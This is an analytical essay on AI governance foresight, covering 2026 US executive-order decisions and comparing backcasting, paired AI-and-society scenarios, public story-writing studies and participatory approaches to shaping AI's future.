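The clearest case of the race story appearing in an actual decision came on 21 May 2026, when Trump called off the signing of an executive order hours before the ceremony. The order would have created a voluntary framework for AI developers to work with the government before releasing advanced models. Trump said that the United States was leading China and that he did not want to "get in the way of that lead". However, Reuters' *Trump postpones AI executive order, cites need to compete with China* (2026) also relays a report that Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg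 and David Sacks had pushed for the delay, and companies had commercial reasons to dislike the order. The delay was also short. By 2 June there was an order asking companies to give the government up to 30 days to assess frontier models before release, according to *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance* (Cameron, 2026).

That order may be the best recent example of a warning that prompted action. Anthropic had warned that its Mythos model could supercharge cyberattacks, and *Trump says he's postponing signing an executive order on AI* (Binkley, 2026) links the push for government vetting to growing concern among banks and other institutions about AI's ability to find software flaws. The warning was about a system that already existed, and officials could ask to test it. If no major wave of attacks follows, it will be hard to tell whether the order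 helped or the fears were overstated, as some security experts had already told Reuters they were.

Broader warnings have had less success. In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI called for slower development so that safety work could catch up. Trump replied that "negative forces" were raising "things that won't happen" (*Trump downplays AI curbs as US races China for tech lead*, 2026). In *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, Garekar (2026) found Congress divided and inactive.

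A warning can also backfire. Marcus, in *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, argues that people who described AGI as almost unimaginably powerful made officials such as the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, more eager to have it. This is plausible because a machine that could destroy an enemy sounds useful to a military planner. But proving Marcus's claim, like proving the others, would require evidence of a decision that Hegseth would have made differently without the warning.

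## Which methods give society's choices a larger part?

If warnings about AI can backfire, researchers could instead describe a future that people want and work out how to reach it. Köves, Feher and colleagues (2024) argue in *Entangled AI* that such visions can influence events just as predictions can. Their example is the visions of a sustainable future that have guided much technological development. Other researchers combine AI scenarios with scenarios of society, ask members of the public to write the scenarios, or start by asking who decides a technology's direction. Each approach could counter technological determinism by giving people's decisions more weight.

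### Working backwards from 2060

In backcasting, planners start with the future they want and work back to the present step by step. Suppose a health ministry wants every hospital in 2040 to be able to change its AI supplier within a month. By 2035, hospitals would need to keep patient records in a common format. By 2030, a law would have to require suppliers to use that format, so drafting should start soon. A forecaster would start from today's contracts instead, and might conclude that two or three suppliers will dominate.

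Köves and colleagues ran two one-day workshops in Hungary in the summer of 2022. Of the 16 participants, seven worked only in universities (two of them as doctoral students) and four only in business. Three combined business with academic or civic work, one ran a non-profit organisation and one was a journalist. All were White and 15 were men. The work had four stages:

1. The group brainstormed for an hour to produce fragments of a vision.
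2. Over five hours, participants moved between small groups and wrote headlines from an ideal future. The researchers merged these into one text, which the participants then revised.
3. In four hours, small groups set goals for 2060 in four areas, then chose steps for 2050, 2040 and 2025.
4. After the workshops, the researchers spent ten hours turning the participants' arguments into a map of causes and effects.

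In the resulting vision, AI helps to meet everyone's basic needs and monitors the natural environment, and anyone can opt out of using it. People live in self-organised communities with "liquid democracy", in which citizens can vote on an issue themselves or lend their vote to someone they trust. Individual well-being is at the centre of the map, and ten factors directly affect it. The researchers, not the participants, named the vision "entangled AI", borrowing a term from quantum physics to express how closely AI, people and nature depend on one another. The metaphor adds little, since ordinary cause and effect explains the links on the map.

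The vision is weakest where factors on the map have arrows leading out but none leading in. Köves and colleagues call these factors preconditions. They include respect for the Earth's limits, continued expert oversight of AI's development, openly available knowledge of how AI systems work, and rewards for useful activities that are unpaid today. The map doesn't show how to bring these about, although they are probably the hardest parts to achieve. Most participants also thought that the profit motive would have to become less dominant. The article doesn't list the steps chosen for 2025, 2040 and 2050, so a minister can't learn from it what to do first.

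Nobody at the workshops mentioned EU regulation, although the European Commission had proposed the AI Act the year before. Köves and colleagues attribute gaps like this to a lack of time. They also report that some technological determinism remained. Participants assumed that AI would become fully capable of developing itself, but treated its purpose, ownership and use as matters for people to decide.

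The researchers say one advantage of backcasting is that it helps to avoid pessimistic and extreme outcomes. But people asked to describe an ideal future will not describe a disaster, so the lack of disasters in their answers is no evidence that disaster is unlikely. For that reason, the researchers' advice to use backcasting alongside forecasting and modelling is sensible.

### The same AI in different societies

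Virmajoki and Laakkonen propose a "dual approach". A team writes one set of scenarios about AI and another about the setting in which people will use it, which can be anything from the whole world to a small group. The team then "injects" each AI scenario into each setting. This gives society complete scenarios of its own, whereas a two-axis grid reduces it to a single variable, such as how far states cooperate. People who know nothing about AI could write the scenarios about society.

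In *Scenarios of AI and Scenarios of the Society*, Virmajoki and Laakkonen (2024) imagine atomic weapons arriving about a decade early to show why the setting matters. In reality, the physicist Leo Szilard filed a patent on the nuclear chain reaction in 1934, and the British War Office turned it down when it was offered. Chemists in Berlin discovered fission in December 1938. The first bomb exploded in July 1945, near the end of the Second World War, and an arms race between two blocs followed.

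If the science behind the atomic bomb had been ready in the early 1930s, it would have arrived during the Great Depression, when Germany was about to rearm under Hitler, Japan was expanding in Asia, and the League of Nations could not stop either. Virmajoki and Laakkonen think short, devastating nuclear wars might have followed, or fear of the bomb might have led to better diplomacy and prevented the Second World War. They do not claim to know which. An earlier date would also have changed where the work was done, because Szilard and other physicists who later fled the Nazis were still based in Germany in 1931.

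The thought experiment shows that a weapon's effects depend on who has it and when. It is less convincing about how the weapon comes to exist, because it assumes that countries with enough resources would have built one. The Manhattan Project cost about $2 billion and employed more than 100,000 people, and a government in a depression might well have refused to pay for it. Virmajoki and Laakkonen call the development of atomic weapons "inevitable" once the scientific breakthroughs had happened. This repeats the claim about arrival, although they argue elsewhere in the paper that technology does not develop in isolation.

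An example with invented numbers shows what the pairing can add. A country has ten million office workers. On the slow path, AI takes over work equivalent to one million of their jobs by 2035, and on the fast path, four million. In one society, companies dismiss the staff they no longer need, and half of those people find other work. In the other, the law requires companies to shorten everybody's hours first, which saves three quarters of the threatened jobs, and half of the people who still lose their jobs find other work.

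| Unemployed office workers in 2035 | Companies dismiss staff first | Companies cut hours first |
|---|---|---|
| Slow AI (1 million jobs' worth of work) | 500,000 | 125,000 |
| Fast AI (4 million jobs' worth of work) | 2,000,000 | 500,000 |

The same AI leaves four times as many people unemployed in the first society as in the second. Fast AI in the second society leaves the same number unemployed as slow AI in the first. A ministry that knew only how fast AI would advance therefore could not predict how many people would need support.

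The table's figures hold only if the law works equally well at both speeds, which is doubtful. On the slow path, 9.75 million people share the work of nine million, so average hours fall by about 8%. On the fast path, nine million share the work of six million, so average hours fall by a third. Workers might not accept the loss of pay, and companies might not agree to make it up. If the law saved only a quarter of the threatened jobs on the fast path, 1.5 million people would be unemployed, much closer to the two million in the first society. A team that writes the two sets of scenarios separately therefore still has to consider how each would change the other.

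Virmajoki and Laakkonen give the example of software that groups research papers by subject and so suggests partners in other disciplines. It would be of little use in a university whose departments resist working together. This example is clear, but their AI scenarios are harder to use because they sort AI techniques by what inspired them, such as the brain, natural selection or physics. A ministry mainly needs to know what the systems can do, what they cost and who controls them, and would have to write scenarios covering these points itself.

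### Stories from 119 Europeans

Experts wrote the vision in Hungary and most of the scenarios described so far. For *Anticipating Impacts*, Kieslich, Diakopoulos and Helberger (2023) asked a wider group to write short stories about generative AI and the news. They collected 156 stories in August and September 2023 through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. A third came from news consumers, a third from journalists and other professional writers ("content creators"), and a third from people working in information technology.

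Each respondent received £11 to write a story of about 300 words, set in their own society five years ahead, on how generative AI could harm the news. The survey form blocked pasted text to discourage people from letting a chatbot write the story. The researchers kept 119 stories after removing 20 that were off topic and 17 that showed at least two of four warning signs of AI use, such as a writing time under 20 minutes.

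The remaining writers lived in 18 EU countries, but 46 of them were in Poland or Portugal. An early trial had drawn too many people from low-wage countries, where £11 is worth more, so the researchers divided the countries into three groups by average salary and set a quota for each. They didn't set quotas for education or ethnicity. About 70% of the writers had a degree and nearly 90% were White, so the study reached beyond the usual experts but included few people from the groups that public debate most often leaves out.

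Two of the researchers separately labelled the harms in the same 30 stories and agreed on a list of labels. One of them then labelled the other 89, adding labels where needed, and the whole team reviewed the extracts. The final list has 50 harms under ten themes: well-being, labour, autonomy, legal rights, media quality, security, trustworthiness, politics, social cohesion and education. Nearly every story described a decline in the quality of news. Job losses and false news were also very common. News consumers wrote more about mental health and trust, technology workers brought up security, and content creators went into the most detail about journalism.

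Kieslich and colleagues compared the results with experts' published lists of the risks of language models and image generators. They found that the stories added the economic position of media workers and the moral dilemmas that follow from it. In one story, a journalist has to choose between an unreliable AI tool and slower research of his own. This detail is a real gain, but the subject was not entirely new, because another expert list that the article cites already included "labor and creativity". The experts also identified AI's environmental harms, which none of the 119 stories mentioned.

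The instructions probably influenced the results too. Before writing, respondents read a summary of the technology's limitations, which covered accuracy, attribution and bias. All three appear among the 50 harms, and it is unclear how often respondents would have raised them without the summary. The task also covered only harms, so an editor cannot use the stories to weigh harms against benefits.

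The stories are most useful for showing how people's decisions lead to harm. Some characters spread false news on purpose, some are careless, and some know the risks but use AI anyway because a competitor is faster. Many writers also included remedies without being asked, such as protests and investigative reporters who expose the problem. Kieslich and colleagues point out that the EU's AI Act focuses far more on individual rights than on such collective action.

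The researchers also asked about a rule, then in the draft AI Act, that would require publishers to label AI-made content. In each group, between 34% and 44% thought it would be highly effective in their story. Content creators were the most doubtful, with 29% expecting it to have no effect, compared with 18% of technology workers and 15% of news consumers. Some doubters argued that malicious actors would ignore the rule, and others argued that readers would stop noticing the labels.

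### Who chooses a technology's direction?

Adrian Smith and Andy Stirling, who study technology policy at the University of Sussex, would start by asking who holds power over social choices about technology, before any scenario is written. UNESCO commissioned an essay from them for a series on "futures literacy", roughly the skill of imagining different futures and using them to think about the present. According to the University of Sussex's *Sussex academics challenge tech‑driven futures in a UNESCO think‑piece* (2026), they argue that power over these choices shapes the future and is concentrated among interests that find it convenient when technology looks inevitable.

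They make five proposals. The questions beside them in this table are illustrations for a team planning the use of AI in hospitals.

| Proposal | Question for the hospital planners |
|---|---|
| Reveal the interests and power behind a technology | Who decided to automate the reading of scans first, and who earns money from it? |
| Support more diverse technological paths | Could hospitals build a shared public system instead of renting private ones? |
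| Show contrasting social and ecological possibilities | What if the time saved went into longer appointments instead of staff cuts? |
| Admit uncertainty, and act with humility and precaution | What could the hospitals still reverse after five years? |
| Widen participation and democracy | Can nurses and patients change the plan, or only comment on it? |

The first question would improve many of the studies described earlier. Kilian and colleagues told their questionnaire respondents to assume continued investment, so nobody had to ask who was investing or why. *Which Way?*, an earlier essay by Stirling, O'Donovan and Ayre (2018), makes a similar point about research funding. People usually leave the choice between lines of research to experts, although economic and institutional strategies strongly influence where the money goes.

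Powerful companies benefit from a belief in inevitability, but a chief executive who says that competition leaves no choice may still be right. The motive is a good reason to check the claim independently, for example by looking at what happened to companies that held back.

Researchers can close off choices too. When Kieslich and colleagues asked how to prevent the harms in the stories, one of the most common answers was not to use generative AI at all. Kieslich and colleagues dismiss a total ban as not viable because it might conflict with freedom of expression. That may be true of a legal ban, but a newspaper can choose not to use AI without violating anyone's rights.

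Critics say UNESCO's own programme steers people while claiming to free them. *Governing anticipation*, which draws on five years of fieldwork among futures consultants, analyses the programme as a way of governing people across borders by "emancipating" their minds. In *Who publishes on Futures Literacy?*, Dayé uses publication data to examine critics' allegation that the programme promotes a "badly masked 'modernization' agenda". Neither criticism is aimed at Smith and Stirling's essay, but anyone who organises a public discussion still decides whom to invite and what to discuss.

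### Do these methods beat the usual ones?

None of these studies had a comparison group that worked on the same question with a standard method. Köves and colleagues had a single panel, and Virmajoki and Laakkonen's paper is conceptual. Kieslich and colleagues come closest, but their respondents had different backgrounds from the experts and also wrote stories instead of compiling lists. The freelance writer's money worries may have come up because freelancers took part, or because a story needs a character who has to earn a living.

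Researchers could separate the two explanations by asking some experts and some members of the public to write stories, and others from both groups to write lists. If the experts' stories also contained Alejandro's dilemma, the format would be the explanation. The result could matter for other studies of professionals. In a news item from Corvinus University, Lilla Vicsek, who co-wrote the backcasting study, describes separate research in which media and technology professionals tended to overlook that AI could take over their own jobs. The content creators in Kieslich and colleagues' study often wrote about this possibility, but the studies differ too much to show why the groups differed.

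A fair way to compare the methods would be to give their proposed steps to budget officials and lawyers, without telling them which method produced each one, and ask whether the person or body named could actually take each step. Counting the social choices in each scenario would be less fair, because a backcasting panel is asked to list such choices.

### Fast progress and determined rivals

Methods that emphasise choice can make the available time look longer than it is. The Hungarian panel chose steps for 2025 and then for 2040, but none for the years between, when some forecasters now expect AI to overtake human AI researchers. Köves and colleagues use a long horizon because a distant date frees people from present habits, but it also lets them skip the years in which governments may have to make the most important decisions.

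Virmajoki and Laakkonen place "transformative AI capabilities" at least 15 years away and pair them with "fundamental societal changes". For the next five years, they pair small improvements in AI with "reactive policy adjustments". This undermines their own proposal, because it leaves out transformative AI arriving in a society whose laws and habits have hardly changed, which may be the combination a government in 2026 most needs to study.

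A desired future can also depend on rivals who do not want it. The European Economic and Social Committee (EESC), which advises the EU on behalf of employers, workers and other groups, held a foresight meeting on AI at work in September 2024. In EESC's *An ideal vision of AI in the world of work* (2024), the EU leads in setting standards for AI by 2035 and its global competitors follow. Achieving this vision depends partly on decisions in Washington and Beijing. EESC's *The future of AI in the world of work* (2024) considers less friendly worlds by varying geopolitical tension and public acceptance of AI, two variables other than how capable AI becomes.

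The Brussels think tank CEPS tried to build such obstacles into the backcasting itself. Participants first develop several plausible futures, then look for policies that would lead to the desired outcomes under the constraints of each (Kyosovska and Crichton Miller, 2026). This is a clear improvement on using a single ideal world, because a policy that depends on friendly rivals will fail in a hostile future.

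The result still depends on which futures the organisers include. In *Building a European AI Ecosystem of Excellence* (Aires, Crichton-Miller and colleagues, 2025), 21 experts produced two futures for 2045. One combined global coordination with market-driven, exponential growth and automation. The other combined global fragmentation with slower, government-led innovation centred on people. Neither combined fragmentation with rapid progress, so the exercise could not show which European policies would still work in an AI race.

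Backcasting panels could deal with competition more directly by asking, for each step, who would lose by taking it first. The Hungarian panel wanted AI systems to be open source, but a company that publishes its code also gives it to its competitors. A law binding every company in the EU would solve that problem within Europe, though foreign companies could still keep their own code secret and use what European companies had published. The EU could extend the law to anyone who sells AI in Europe, but this would work only for companies that value the European market more than keeping their code secret.
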